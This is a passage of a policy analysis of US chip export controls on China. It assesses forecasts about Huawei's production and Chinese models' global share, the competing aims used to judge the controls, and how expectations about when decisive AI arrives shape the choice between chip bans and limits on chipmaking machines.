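Heim's main argument fits the evidence better than the first row suggests, since Chinese models stayed competitive while the United States kept far more compute. Heim's expectation that the shortage would limit China's AI services abroad fits less well. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors strict controls, puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI use at about 1 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in 2026. Some of that use involves open models running on American servers, so Chinese companies did not need the chips to serve it. But a company can still gain influence abroad when users run its models on someone else's hardware.

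Supporters also repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei would produce. AI Frontiers used the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips to call China a marginal producer. Stockpiled Taiwanese dies and Korean memory explain much of the error, so it points to weak enforcement as well as poor forecasting. The AEI prediction is a useful exception because it came from someone who wanted stricter rules and had no wish to play down Chinese production.

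Predictions that China would soon do without foreign technology have not come true either, though its progress has been rapid. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working toward self-sufficiency of over 70 percent. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supplied about half of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and many of those chips contained foreign dies and memory.

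The delay can no longer explain a lack of visible effect from the 2023 chip rule, but supporters can still say that the Chinese lag would have disappeared without the rule, and the passage of time alone can't disprove that. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how large a lag they expect with the rule and without it.

### Which aim the verdicts use

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are supposed to achieve. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) judges them by delay and added cost, and writes that they "need not be perfect to be powerful". The controls clearly work by that test, but it is easy to pass because almost any restriction raises somebody's costs. FDD would also need to say how much delay is enough to justify the controls.

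David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, and he attributed much of this gap to the controls. The 2027 forecast can be checked soon. But it compares individual chips, and Huawei has made up some of the difference by making more of them.

AI Frontiers judges the controls separately for each aim. It considers them a success against Chinese chipmaking and Chinese data centers abroad, but largely a failure against Chinese models. By mid-2025, the only announced data center project abroad was for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement.

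People who call the controls harmful usually worry most about American business. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but thinks that losing the whole Chinese market does more damage than it prevents. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the policy "largely a failure since day one". A later ITIF report, *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China.

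That number is for a hypothetical break far larger than the present controls. In the model, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the lost sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain $62 billion between them. So even on ITIF's figures, the first-year loss would mostly benefit American allies. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* makes the stronger claim that the controls both hurt American companies and speed up Chinese innovation. It relies partly on the New York Fed study, which supports only the claim about American companies.

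The military aim gets the least attention, although BIS stated it first. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, examines it using the Chinese army's procurement documents. These can show what the army wants to buy, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would achieve with more chips or whether it already gets enough.

### How soon decisive AI arrives

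People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the controls because they expect different things from AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that how to judge the controls depends on whether AI transforms the world within two to three years or takes a decade or more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise treats advanced AI as the goal and chips as a means to it.

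IAPS calculates that 900,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips equal about two years of Chinese chip production, or closer to one year using Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's production. If blocking their sale delays China's compute supply by a year and decisive AI is three years away, China loses a third of the remaining time, and American companies might build it first. If decisive AI is fifteen years away, Chinese factories have plenty of time to make up the loss, while Nvidia goes without the sales and Huawei has years with less competition at home.

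This argument also works only if being first matters. Brookings reports that Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, would be hard for a rival to imitate quickly. If they are right, even a lead of several months could be decisive. DeepSeek matched the first reasoning models within about four months, which is some reason to doubt them. But a company with superintelligence could use it to speed up its own research, which might make its next advance much harder to match.

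Brookings accepted this reasoning but concluded that the controls should be relaxed, because it thought superintelligence was not near. Its evidence was that progress had stalled, but progress has continued. This removes its main reason for relaxing the controls, although it does not prove that superintelligence is close.

A long wait for advanced AI does not automatically favor selling chips. Heim argues for keeping the lead because, if AI spreads gradually through the economy, the country with more compute can run more of it every year. The expected arrival date matters more for choosing between controls. Limits on chipmaking machines take years to have an effect, so they can do little about AI that arrives in 2028. Only a ban on chips or rented computing power works fast enough. Over fifteen years, limits on the machines matter more, because the machines determine how many chips China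 can make for itself.
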